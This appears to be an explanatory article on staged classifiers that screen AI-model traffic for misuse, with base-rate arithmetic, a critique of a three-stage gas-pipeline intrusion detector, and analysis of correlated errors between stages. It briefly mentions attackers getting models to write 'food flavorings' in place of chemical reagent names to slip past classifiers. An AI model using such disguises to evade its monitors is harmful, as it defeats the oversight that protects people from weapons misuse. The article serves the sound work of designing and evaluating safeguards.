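# Staged classifiers for detecting misuse of AI models: does a gate followed by category-specific classifiers cut false alarms?

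## What is a staged misuse classifier, and what counts as a false alarm?

A misuse classifier is a program that analyzes requests to an AI model, and often the model's answers, to estimate whether the conversation would help someone cause serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. A staged misuse classifier divides that work among two or more programs. The first, called the gate, processes all the traffic, so it has to use little compute, and it selects what the later stages examine. The later classifiers are slower and more thorough, and often each is trained for one category of misuse. Engineers call the chain a cascade when each stage receives only what the previous stage passed on.

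Screening of this kind is now routine. Anthropic runs automated classifiers on every request to its Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models, and they check everything the model reads, not only the user's latest message. The staged version is older than chatbots. Researchers in intrusion detection, which monitors networks for attacks, were chaining classifiers years earlier, sometimes to protect industrial plant run by SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) systems. These systems let operators monitor and control equipment spread over a wide area, with a central site that collects data from remote field stations and sends commands back. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, lists electricity, water, oil and natural gas among the things such systems distribute. Researchers tested one three-stage attack detector on a gas pipeline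 network.

The two fields use the word "misuse" differently. In intrusion detection, it refers to a detection method. COAST's *Intrusion Classification*, a reference page from Purdue University, defines misuse intrusions as well-defined attacks on known weak points, detectable by watching for particular actions, and anomaly intrusions as departures from normal use. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) calls the first method signature detection. According to the paper, signatures catch known attacks quickly but tend to miss new ones. An anomaly detector can catch a new attack, but an attacker may gradually train it to treat bad behaviour as normal.

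In AI, misuse means harmful use of a model by a person. In the Google DeepMind paper *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) are concerned with people who use language models for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Even so, AI misuse classifiers are closer to signature-based detection, because developers decide in advance what content is off limits and train the classifiers on examples of it. A trained classifier should generalise further than a list of signatures, but how much further has to be tested.

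### One request, from gate to verdict

A pharmacology student might ask a model how scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. The question is harmless, but a classifier could easily flag it by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) mentions this research, which led to the blood pressure drug captopril, as an example of medicine that begins with a toxin.

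In several recent systems the gate is a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations of the model being monitored. Activations are the numbers the model computes at each of its layers for each token (a word or piece of a word). A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculated that a probe on all layers of Google's open model Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter model as the classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

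The system compares the probe's score with a threshold. If the score stays below it, the student gets an answer and no other classifier runs. If the score goes above it, the system escalates the exchange, sending the request and response together to a later stage. It sends both because a response can look harmless without the request. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, for example, attackers persuaded models to write "food flavorings" in place of the names of chemical reagents.

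### Three designs that look alike

If the gate escalates the venom question, what happens to the student depends on which outputs the later stage can return and what the gate was designed to detect.

In a labelling design, the later stage only identifies the kind of attack. Its possible labels might be "toxin", "pathogen" and "chemical weapon". It labels the student's question "toxin" and can't correct the gate's false alarm, because it has no "benign" label.

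In a verifier design, the later stage can overrule the gate by answering "benign". The student then gets the answer, perhaps after a short pause. Anthropic and Google both use cascades of this type, although in Google's version the probe decides alone when the score is very high or very low, and the second classifier decides only the cases in between. In industrial control, *HydroJEV* (2026) describes a fast screen for water distribution networks that may decide a case alone only when it finds a harmless cause, such as a sensor fault. All other cases, including those where the screen fails to run, go to a slower judge, because dismissing a real attack would be the worst mistake.

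In a subject-gate design, the gate sorts by topic and a later stage judges harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this arrangement for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The gate correctly labels the venom question "biology", and there is no error to overrule because the gate hasn't judged whether the student intends harm. The drawback is that every biology student's homework goes to the later stage.

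People confuse these designs, sometimes within a single paper. In *Towards Multi-Stage Intrusion Detection using IP Flow Records*, Umer, Sher and Khan (2016) proposed a gate that separates normal from malicious network flows (summary records of connections) and a second stage that names the attack. They wrote that the second stage reduces false positives because it marks a flow that fits no attack type as "unknown". A stage that did this would act at least partly as a verifier. But their formula for the second stage always picks the attack type with the highest score, so it never returns "unknown" and describes a pure labelling design. The gate also sends an initial alert before the second stage has examined anything. They left testing to future work, so the paper has no results on how the second stage affects false alarms.

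### Measuring the errors

Imagine a service that handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the benign ones. The numbers are invented, but they are not outlandish, and they produce this daily count:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |
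| Total | about 10,090 | about 9,989,910 | 10,000,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, here 90 out of 100. The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that it flags, 0.1%. Both describe the classifier's behaviour on one row of the table. The base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful, describes the world instead: 100 in 10 million, or 0.001%. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful, and it depends on all of these. Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate:

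precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

For the imaginary service, this gives 90 out of roughly 10,090 alarms, or about 0.9%. The classifier handles 99.9% of benign exchanges correctly, but more than 99 of every 100 alarms are false.

Most people find this surprising, and ignoring the base rate when judging a positive result is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson applied the argument to intrusion detection. He imagined a small computer installation that produces a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting about ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 belong to an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it raised 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of its alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that people would by then ignore them. He concluded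 that such a detector is limited much more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks.

The same is true of the 10-million-exchange service. Perfect recall would raise its precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%. A tenfold cut in the false-positive rate would raise it to about 8%, and the rate would have to fall to roughly 1 in 110,000 for half of all alarms to be real. The exercise's weak point is its base rate, which Axelsson admitted he had assumed and not measured. With 1,000 harmful exchanges a day instead of 100, precision would also rise to about 8% without any improvement in the classifier. He also treated intrusion as a single yes-or-no question, though he noted that real detectors face many kinds of intrusion, some harder to spot than others.

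A classifier's precision on one set of data is therefore a poor guide to its precision on another. On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign exchanges, the same classifier would produce 900 true alarms and about one false alarm, a precision of 99.9%. Choosing deliberately difficult test cases can instead lower the measured precision. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported a precision of 0.647 for its second-stage monitor on a set of hard prompts, which is not an estimate of its precision on live traffic.

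False-positive rates also need care, because each is measured over a particular population of benign items. *Detecting Data Exfiltration through I2P Anonymity Networks* (2026) tests a two-stage detector for network traffic. Its first stage, which is similar to the subject gate, picks out traffic that uses I2P, a network for anonymous communication. Its second stage judges whether someone is smuggling data out. The second stage wrongly flagged 150 of 1,193 legitimate browsing sessions, or 12.57%. That rate covers only legitimate I2P sessions, and I2P made up 12.4% of all traffic. If nearly all of the I2P traffic were legitimate, the false alarms would come to about 1.6% of everything on the network. The 12.57% rate matters more to an ordinary I2P user.

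Developers often publish a flag rate instead, the share of all traffic that the system finally flags, rightly or wrongly. In the imaginary service it is 10,090 out of 10 million. This is almost identical to the false-positive rate, because harmful exchanges are so rare that nearly every flag is a mistake. The two rates are therefore easy to confuse. Cunningham and colleagues reported a flag rate of 0.05% for Anthropic's system and defined it as "the proportion of queries refused", which covers all queries. Anthropic's announcement, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, described the same 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", which is a false-positive rate.

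Whether the slip matters depends on the base rate, which is the share of exchanges that are harmful. A 0.05% flag rate on 10 million exchanges a day produces 5,000 flags. At least 4,900 of them are false if 100 exchanges are harmful, but all of them could be correct if 5,000 are. The flag rate is the same in both cases, so you can't tell from it how many flags are false. A falling flag rate doesn't prove that false alarms have fallen, because the rate also falls when the classifier misses more attacks or attackers move elsewhere.

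### What a false alarm costs

For users, a false alarm is a benign exchange that the whole system acts on as if it were misuse. Escalation alone does not count. If the gate sends the venom question to a verifier that clears it, the developer has used some computing power and the student has at most waited a moment.

"Benign" is harder to define. Anthropic counts a flag as a false positive when the content falls outside the scope set for blocking. For Claude Fable 5, that scope includes dual-use work such as virology and molecular design, which has both beneficial and harmful applications. If the classifier blocks a vaccine researcher's legitimate request, the researcher would call it a false alarm, but the developer would count the flag as correct because the request was within that scope. A false-positive rate based on the developer's scope therefore excludes such cases.

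The mildest response to a flag is usually a fallback, in which a less capable model answers instead of the one the user chose. Flagged biology requests to Fable 5, for example, go to Opus 5. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users, because the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months. An update in August 2026 cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Someone asking about a lab result may barely notice a fallback, but it can remove a professional biologist's reason for using the model.

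With a refusal, the user gets no answer. If users switch off automatic fallback on Fable 5, a flagged message pauses the conversation until they edit it or send it to another model themselves. Anthropic also bills for some requests that its biology classifiers block before the model produces any output, a policy meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

Human review shifts the burden to the developer. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing the imaginary service's 10,090 daily alarms would take about 840 hours. More than a hundred people would have to work full days to find 90 harmful exchanges, and they would probably miss some. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, so he turned to studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills. He judged from them that most people would have lost faith in a device by the time half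 its alarms were false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma, in which acting on every alarm is expensive but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless.

An account ban is the most severe of these responses, since it cuts a person off from every use of the service over what may be a few exchanges. OpenAI, which can suspend or ban accounts that cross its risk thresholds, concedes that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool" where the same knowledge serves attackers and defenders. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. That is about one appeal in ten, but fewer than four bans in every thousand. Neither fraction is a false-positive rate for misuse classifiers, because the bans also cover breaches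 of the terms of service and use from unsupported regions, and some people banned by mistake will never have appealed.

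## How did a three-stage attack detector perform on a gas pipeline network?

*Intrusion Detection and Identification System Design and Performance Evaluation* (Khan and Serpen, 2022) describes a three-stage attack detector for a small gas pipeline. A gate separates normal traffic from attacks, a second classifier sorts the attacks into seven classes, and specialist classifiers then identify each attack as one of 35 types. The detector labelled most attacks correctly, but the later stages only label what the gate flags, so they cannot reverse a false alarm. The published accuracy also needs correcting before it is compared with other work.

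### The pipeline and its traffic

The pipeline is a scaled-down laboratory model at Mississippi State University, with a pressure sensor, a pump, a valve and a controller that regulates the pressure. Turnipseed (2015), in *A New SCADA Dataset for Intrusion Detection System Research*, recorded the messages on its network while simulating ordinary operators and attackers. The recording replaced an earlier dataset that was too easy to classify. According to Anthi, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *A three-tiered intrusion detection system for industrial control systems*, classifiers had scored 98–100% on it because some parameters revealed the correct labels.

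The new dataset has 274,628 records, one for each message. Of these, 214,580 are normal and 60,048, or about 22%, belong to attacks. Each record holds up to 17 values, such as the device address, message length, target pressure, measured pressure and time. It also has three increasingly detailed labels: normal or attack, the class of attack, and the exact type.

Two of the seven attack classes falsify the pressure readings that the pipeline sends to its operators. "Naive" response injections report random or negative pressures, as an attacker who knows little about the process might. "Complex" ones report plausible behaviour, such as a slowly rising pressure. Three more classes send harmful commands that switch the pump or valve, change the control settings, or misuse the protocol's function codes, for example to restart a device. The remaining two are denial of service, which disrupts communication,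 and reconnaissance, which gathers information about the system.

### How Khan and Serpen trained each stage

Every stage is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each learn from a random sample of the training data and vote on the answer. Khan and Serpen split the records into three equal parts with the same mix of classes, trained on two parts and tested on the third. They repeated this until each part had been the test set. The three rounds gave nearly identical results, so they published the figures for only one round.

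The gate trained on all 183,039 training records, labelled only "normal" or "attack". The seven-class classifier trained on the 40,138 attacks that remained after the 142,901 normal records were removed. Each specialist then trained only on the attacks in its own class. There were six specialists because denial of service has just one type in this dataset and didn't need one.

In use, only records that the gate labels as attacks go to the seven-class classifier, and the predicted class determines which specialist handles each record next.

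Deleting the normal records makes sense if the aim is to tell attacks apart, because normal records would otherwise outnumber attacks by more than three to one. It also means that no classifier after the gate was trained on normal traffic.

### What the gate got wrong, and what the later stages got wrong

The gate's results on the 91,589 test records were:

| | Gate answers "attack" | Gate answers "normal" | Total |
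|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 18,597 | 1,313 | 19,910 |
| Normal | 370 | 71,309 | 71,679 |

The detector raised 370 false alarms, a false-positive rate of 0.52%, and missed 1,313 attacks, or 6.6% of them. Its overall accuracy was 98.16%. About 98% of its alarms were real, but this precision was high in large part because more than one in five test records was an attack.

The seven-class classifier put 93.79% of attacks in the right class. Of its 1,236 errors, 1,161 were mix-ups between naive and complex response injections. Both kinds of attack tamper with the measured pressure, and Khan and Serpen point out that both often report values between 2 and 10 kPa. A single record with a pressure of 6 kPa may not show which class it belongs to. They concluded that the classifier needs new features to separate the two.

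The specialists for these two classes were also the weakest:

| Specialist | Attack types to separate | Test records | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive response injection | 4 | 2,531 | 82.30% |
| Complex response injection | 7 | 4,292 | 87.79% |
| State commands | 5 | 2,539 | 99.37% |
| Parameter commands | 12 | 6,862 | 99.32% |
| Function codes | 3 | 1,666 | 99.94% |
| Reconnaissance | 3 | 1,293 | 99.47% |

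The specialist for parameter commands separates twelve attack types almost perfectly, so the number of types doesn't explain the difference. Each of those attacks changes a particular setting, such as the target pressure, and leaves a trace in that setting's column. But the naive response injections include three random-value attacks and one that reports negative pressures, and these look the same when a random value is negative.

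Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022), in *A False Sense of Security?*, inspected the dataset and found that one of the three random-value attacks mostly reports pressures within the normal range, such as 7.52, while the other two report values like 0 or 6.9 × 10³¹. Khan and Serpen's specialist identified all 706 test records of the first attack, presumably because nothing else in the class looks so ordinary. But those normal-looking values should also make the attack hard to tell from a complex response injection, so it may well account for many of the errors at the previous stage, where a classifier chooses which specialist receives each record.

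Confusing these attacks with one another probably does little harm, because the operator can't trust the pressure readings whichever label appears. But a false alarm can lead the operator to act against an attack that isn't happening.

### Why no false alarm could be removed

As in any labelling design, the later stages can't clear a message that the gate has flagged. If the gate flags an operator's legitimate change to the target pressure, the seven-class classifier might label the message "parameter command" and the specialist classifier might then narrow that to "setpoint attack". The false alarm would remain, with a more specific label.

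The later classifiers have no benign label to assign, so all 370 false alarms would remain alarms. The whole system therefore has the same false-positive rate as its gate, 0.52%, and would have it even if every later classifier were perfect. The later classifiers also can't catch the 1,313 missed attacks, because the gate never passes them on. They can only improve the description of alarms the gate has already raised.

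The extra detail might even do some harm. Operators could take an alarm that names a specific attack as a sign that a second classifier has confirmed the first, but the second classifier does not check whether an attack happened. This is only a worry, because Khan and Serpen did not test how operators respond to such labels. They wanted to find out whether a detector could identify dozens of attack types at all, not to reduce false alarms, and their design is reasonable for that purpose.

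### Correcting the combined accuracy

Khan and Serpen tested the later stages on different records from those the gate would have passed on. The seven-class classifier scored 93.79% on all 19,910 true attacks in the test set, including the 1,313 that the gate had missed. The test also left out the 370 normal records that the gate had mistaken for attacks. In a working cascade, the classifier would receive 18,967 records and would be certain to mislabel the 370 normal ones.

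The specialists had a similar advantage, because Khan and Serpen gave each one only records that truly belonged to its class. The seven-class classifier labelled 650 naive response injections "complex". In use, any of these that the gate passed on would go to the complex specialist, which has no correct label for them.

To compare their detector with earlier ones, Khan and Serpen combined the accuracies of the first two stages by multiplying the gate's 98.16% by the seven-class classifier's 93.79%, which gave 92.06%. But the gate's accuracy is measured on all records, most of them normal, while the classifier's is measured only on attacks. Multiplying them treats normal records as if the second stage also had to classify them correctly, even though the gate's "normal" label is final.

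The published tables allow a better estimate. The gate correctly clears 71,309 normal records. It also catches 18,597 attacks, and if the seven-class classifier is right about 93.79% of those, it names about 17,440 of them correctly. Together that makes about 88,750 correct answers out of 91,589:

(71,309 + 0.9379 × 18,597) / 91,589 ≈ 96.9%

This assumes that the two classifiers make their errors independently. If they tend to fail on the same attacks, the combined accuracy is higher, because an attack that both get wrong counts as only one error. The combined accuracy could range from 96.8%, if no attack defeats both classifiers, to 98.2%, if the gate misses every attack that the seven-class classifier would mislabel. Khan and Serpen's calculation therefore understated their detector's accuracy by about five percentage points.

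The paper gives no combined figure for all three stages. Assuming again that errors are independent, the seven-class classifier and the specialists would correctly identify the type of about 89% of the attacks they received. Including the attacks that the gate missed, about 84% of all attacks would get the right label out of 35. That is good for so many types, though less impressive than a list of specialists with accuracies above 99%. The paper's introduction claims that the detector identified 28 types with high accuracy, but the tables support the 24 given in its conclusion.

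### Did it beat earlier detectors?

The paper's comparison table doesn't support the abstract's claim that the multi-stage classifier performed "markedly better" than those in earlier studies. Four of the seven other results in the table are higher than 92.06%, and all four are also higher than the corrected 96.9%.

Two of them exceed 99%. *Machine Learning for Reliable Network Attack Detection in SCADA Systems* (Lopez Perez, Adamsky and colleagues) reached 99.41% with one random forest that chose directly between "normal" and the seven attack classes. *Improving intrusion detection in SCADA systems using stacking ensemble of tree-based models* (Nguyen, Le and Cung, 2022) reached 99.62% on the same eight classes. It combined the outputs of three tree-based models with a small neural network.

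Khan and Serpen discount the first of these results because Lopez Perez and colleagues trained on 80% of the data and tested on 20%, while Khan and Serpen used 67% and 33%. They suggest that a different split could alter the attack signatures in the data, but they don't raise this objection against Nguyen and colleagues, who also used an 80/20 split. An 80% share does give a classifier a fifth more training data, but it would be surprising if that cut the error rate from about 3% to 0.6%.

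The treatment of missing values is a more likely cause. Most messages carry only some of the 17 values. A request to read the pressure, for instance, contains neither a pressure nor any control settings. Khan and Serpen filled the gaps with statistical estimates based on the other values. Lopez Perez and colleagues, and later Nguyen and colleagues, copied the last known value from an earlier record. With copying, a pressure reading comes with the most recent target pressure, so a classifier can check whether the two fit together. Lopez Perez and colleagues compared four ways of filling the gaps. For one of their algorithms, a support vector machine, copying gave the best results and two methods based on clustering gave the worst.

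Filling gaps with copied values may also make a test easier than real use. Nguyen and colleagues filled the gaps before they split the data, so a test record could share copied values with its neighbours in the training set. A live detector could legitimately use earlier messages, but it would not have been trained on labelled records from moments before and after the one it was classifying. None of these papers separates the effect of the split from the effect of the filling, so the difference between 96.9% and 99.4% can't be attributed to the number of stages.

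### An earlier three-tier detector on the same data

The closest comparison is the three-tier detector that Anthi and colleagues published a year earlier. It also has a gate, a classifier for the seven classes and a last tier for the 35 types. The main design difference is that its last tier uses one classifier for all 35 types, while Khan and Serpen use a separate classifier for the types in each class.

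| | Khan and Serpen | Anthi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms among normal records | 370 of 71,679 (0.52%) | 2,785 of 63,831 (4.4%) |
| Attacks missed by the gate | 1,313 of 19,910 (6.6%) | 7,100 of 18,558 (38%) |
| Attacks put in the right class | 93.8% | 76.6% |
| Attacks given the right type | about 89% | about 43% |

The last two rows exclude the gate's effect, because Anthi and colleagues also tested their second tier on every true attack, including those the gate had missed. The 89% is the estimate given above, and the 43% is the best result among the ten algorithms they tried on their first test set.

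They reported F-measures, which combine precision and recall in one number, of 87.4%, 74.5% and 41.2% for the three tiers. The first figure is high even though the gate misses 38% of attacks. It is an average weighted by the number of records, and more than three quarters of the records are normal, so it mostly reflects performance on normal traffic.

Khan and Serpen's detector is better on every row, but it would be premature to credit its specialists, even though Anthi and colleagues had suggested dividing the data by attack as a next step. One gate's false alarm rate is more than eight times the other's, before any specialist is involved. Both gates are random forests, built in Weka and trained on the same dataset to distinguish normal from attack, so the difference must come from how the two teams prepared their data.

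Anthi and colleagues removed the device address and the time from every record so that their models could not base decisions on a specific device or moment. Khan and Serpen list both among their features and don't mention removing them. With the time available, a random forest could learn when during the recording the attacks took place. If Khan and Serpen shuffled the records before splitting them, the test set would contain records from those same moments, and the forest would score well by recognizing them, which wouldn't help it on another day. Neither paper tests this suspicion, but it suggests that the 0.52% is closer to a best case than to what an operator should expect.

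The comparison in Khan and Serpen's paper has two further flaws. They cite the wrong paper for the only earlier results on all 35 types that they could find, a precision of 0.586 and a recall of 0.434, which come from Anthi and colleagues' random forest. They also compare these figures with the accuracies of their individual specialists, each of which chose among at most twelve types and received only records of the right class. The table's comparison, 89% against 43%, is fairer. The gap is still large, and the specialists may account for part of it, but the experiments can't show how much.

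All of these tests are also limited because their training and test data contain the same types of attack. When Kus and colleagues trained a random forest on this dataset without any parameter-command attacks, the share of those attacks it caught fell from 97.8% to 2.2%. Khan and Serpen's 6.6% miss rate therefore applies to types of attack that the gate was trained on.

### The same gate on ten million exchanges

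Even on a pipeline, a false-positive rate of 0.52% is a bigger problem than it sounds. If the network carried one message a second, the gate would raise about 450 false alarms a day even with no attacks, and each would be labelled as a specific attack.

Suppose the gate had the same error rates on the imaginary AI service, where 100 of the 10 million exchanges a day are harmful. It would catch about 93 of the harmful exchanges and raise about 51,600 false alarms a day. Its precision would fall from 98% to just under 0.2%, or about one real case in every 550 alarms, because the base rate would be 0.001% instead of 22%. With the error rates of Anthi and colleagues' gate, it would catch 62 harmful exchanges and raise about 436,000 false alarms a day.

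These figures don't predict how any AI developer's classifier would perform, since a conversation has little in common with a message to a valve. A developer could reduce false alarms by raising the gate's threshold, though the gate would then miss more attacks. Adding category-specific classifiers like Khan and Serpen's would not remove any of the 51,600 false alarms.

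## When does a second stage remove false alarms?

A verifier can clear a false alarm raised by the gate, which Khan and Serpen's later classifiers cannot do. How many it removes depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the gate, so adding an accurate verifier to an accurate gate can still remove few false alarms.

### Multiplying the error rates

The imaginary service from earlier handles 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful. Its classifier, with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, raised about 10,000 false alarms a day. Suppose the developer keeps that classifier as a verifier and puts a gate in front of it that escalates 95% of harmful exchanges and 5% of benign ones. These figures are illustrative, as are those for the 40 categories further on.

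A benign exchange now becomes a false alarm only if both classifiers flag it. The gate escalates about 500,000 benign exchanges a day. If the two classifiers make their errors independently, the verifier flags its usual 0.1% of these, or about 500. The false-positive rates multiply:

5% × 0.1% = 0.005%

The recalls multiply as well, because the system catches a harmful exchange only if both classifiers flag it:

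95% × 90% = 85.5%

The second stage cuts false alarms from 10,000 a day to 500, while the system catches 85 or 86 harmful exchanges instead of 90. Precision rises from 0.9% to about 15%. The trade looks so good because the second stage passes only 5% of the false alarms but 95% of the harmful exchanges that the gate flags.

Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, do the same calculation with likelihood ratios. A classifier's likelihood ratio is its recall divided by its false-positive rate, and the combined ratio for independent stages is the product of their individual ratios. The paper's example comes from automated security testing, where one program attacks a chatbot and another scores whether the attack worked. A crude scorer that searches for telltale phrases might have 90% recall and a 30% false-positive rate, giving a ratio of 3. If 5% of attacks succeed, only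 14% of its positive verdicts are correct. Adding a second judge with 85% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, a ratio of 8.5, raises the combined ratio to 25.5 and the precision to 57%. In 1,000 attempts, the judge would remove about 256 of the scorer's 285 false positives and wrongly reject about 7 of its 45 correct ones. These results are calculated from assumed error rates, and they too rely on independence.

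Independence is a strong assumption. It means that, among benign exchanges, the gate's decision to flag one tells you nothing about whether the verifier will flag it too. A formula that avoids the assumption appears in a supplement by Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*. The false-positive rate of the pair is simply the share of benign items that both stages flag. That share can also be written as a product:

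gate's false-positive rate × verifier's false-positive rate on the benign exchanges that the gate escalates

The second factor is the one to measure, because a verifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary traffic may wrongly flag a much larger share of the harmless traffic that a gate escalates. If that share is 2%, the verifier flags 10,000 of the 500,000 escalated exchanges, and the service has as many false alarms as it had without the gate.

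### Ten weak stages that find faces

The best-known cascade detects faces in photographs. Viola and Jones (2001), in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, scanned each photograph in small square patches, at every position and at several sizes. Their 130 test photographs produced about 75 million patches and contained 507 faces, or one face for every 148,000 patches, so faces were even rarer than harmful exchanges are in the imaginary service. Each stage permanently rejected a patch or sent it to a more complex stage, and the detector reported a face only where a patch passed every stage.

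In a longer version of the paper, *Robust Real-Time Face Detection*, Viola and Jones calculated how accurate each stage has to be. Ten stages that each keep 99% of the faces they receive will together find 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of all faces. If each stage also lets through 30% of the patches without a face, the cascade's false-positive rate is 0.3¹⁰, which is about 0.0006%, or one in 170,000, even though a classifier that is wrong on 30% of benign items would be useless alone.

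Viola and Jones measured each stage's rates only on the patches that reach it, so multiplying the rates gives an exact result without assuming that the stages are independent. A 30% false-positive rate is hard to achieve at the tenth stage, because every remaining patch without a face has already passed nine classifiers. They warned that later stages get harder examples and therefore have higher false-positive rates at the same recall.

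They addressed this by training each later stage to correct the errors of the ones before it. After building each stage, they ran the unfinished cascade over photographs without faces, collected the patches it wrongly accepted, and trained the next stage on those. Even so, the finished 2001 detector had 38 stages.

A developer who wants a verifier to clear the question about snake venom should train it on harmless questions that the gate has flagged. Khan and Serpen instead deleted all normal records before training their later classifiers.

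### Forty categories and one gate

With many categories, false alarms add up before any gate is involved. Imagine 40 specialists, one for each category of misuse, that all examine every exchange. Each may answer "benign", and the system acts if any of them flags the exchange. Suppose each has a false-positive rate of 0.01%, ten times better than the classifier in the earlier example. If their errors are independent, the share of benign exchanges that at least one of them flags is:

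1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.4%

That is roughly 39,900 false alarms a day. The total would be lower if the specialists' mistakes overlapped, and would fall to 1,000 if all 40 made exactly the same mistakes.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured this kind of overlap for seven safeguards around an open-weight chatbot, any of which could stop a prompt. They used 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones. Tested one at a time, the safeguards refused 60 different prompts in total. They would have refused about 81 if their errors were independent, and 39 if their errors overlapped completely, since the strictest safeguard refused 39 alone. Part of the overlap probably came from the chatbot, which refused eight of the prompts with no safeguard.

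However, when Alotaibi and Ahmed ran all seven safeguards together, the system refused 83 prompts, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the safeguards add instructions or scramble characters in what the chatbot reads, and in combination they caused new refusals. The formulas here apply only when every classifier judges the same unaltered exchange.

Now put the gate in front of the 40 specialists, so that they see only the 5% of benign traffic that it escalates. The false alarms that remain are the exchanges that would fool a specialist and that the gate also escalates. Their number depends on the overlap:

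| Share of the specialists' mistakes that the gate also escalates | Correlation between gate and specialists on benign traffic | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 0 | about 2,000 |
| 25% | 0.06 | about 10,000 |
| 50% | 0.13 | about 20,000 |
| 100% (the same exchanges fool both) | 0.28 | about 39,900 |

The gate's false-positive rate is 5% in every row, but it removes 95%, half or none of the false alarms, depending on the overlap.

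The middle column follows from a formula that Alotaibi and Ahmed give for any two yes-or-no classifiers. Write f₁ and f₂ for their false-positive rates and ρ for the correlation between their flags on benign traffic. The share of benign exchanges that both flag is then:

f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂))

When errors are rare, the product f₁f₂ is tiny, and even a small correlation makes the other term much larger than it. With f₁ at 5% and f₂ at 0.4%, a correlation of 0.1, which most people would call weak, raises the daily false alarms from 2,000 to about 15,700. The coefficient can't reach 1 here because the gate flags far more exchanges than the specialists do, and the overlap is complete at 0.28. A reported correlation of 0.2 between two stages may therefore be high enough to be a problem.

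Medical tests give an idea of how much the errors of two stages can overlap in practice. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) reports results for a test that detects blood in stool, a possible sign of bowel cancer. Of 1,299 patients without cancer, 129 had a false positive on the first test, and 63 of those were positive again on a repeat test, so requiring two positive results would remove about half of the false positives. If the errors were independent, multiplying the error rates would have left about 11, a reduction of more than 90%. The errors probably overlap because some patients bleed for reasons other than cancer, and a repeat test finds the same blood.

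This was the same test done twice, so it is close to a worst case for a cascade. In principle, the overlap could also be smaller than chance would produce, if the gate were unusually good at judging the exchanges that the specialists get wrong. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on tests for animal disease, describes this as very unlikely for tests that work in similar ways, because such tests tend to agree more in their wrong decisions.

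### Why two classifiers make the same mistakes

Some harmless exchanges are hard for almost any classifier to distinguish from misuse. The venom question mentions a toxin, its isolation and its effect on blood pressure, and the second classifier receives the same text as the gate. To remove the false alarm, it must have learned something the gate hasn't, such as how drug discovery differs from poisoning.

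A second stage is less likely to remove false alarms if it shares training data with the first. If that data has thousands of harmful exchanges about toxins and only a handful of harmless ones, both stages may learn that isolating a toxin is a sign of misuse. Making the second stage larger won't fix this, because it can learn the same wrong association more precisely. A wrong label in the data can also mislead both stages.

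A shared base model is another source of overlap. Developers often build a classifier by further training a pretrained language model, and two classifiers built from the same model start with the same internal representation of text. If that representation places medical and malicious questions about venom close together, both classifiers will have difficulty separating them.

Considerable evidence shows that language models share errors, though most of it doesn't come from misuse classifiers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more answers to choose from, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models agreed more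 in their errors when they came from the same company or shared a base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even across companies, so buying the verifier from another developer may not be enough to avoid shared errors.

This is indirect evidence about cascades. Kim and colleagues measured which wrong answer two models chose when both were wrong. A misuse classifier can be wrong about a benign exchange only by flagging it, so a cascade's false alarms depend on how often both classifiers flag the same benign exchange.

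*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to that question. It compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and finds that their errors correlate at 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests overlapping training data as one explanation. But forecasting exaggerates the effect, because an event that nobody could foresee produces an error in all three models at once, and classifying a harmless chemistry question doesn't depend on such events.

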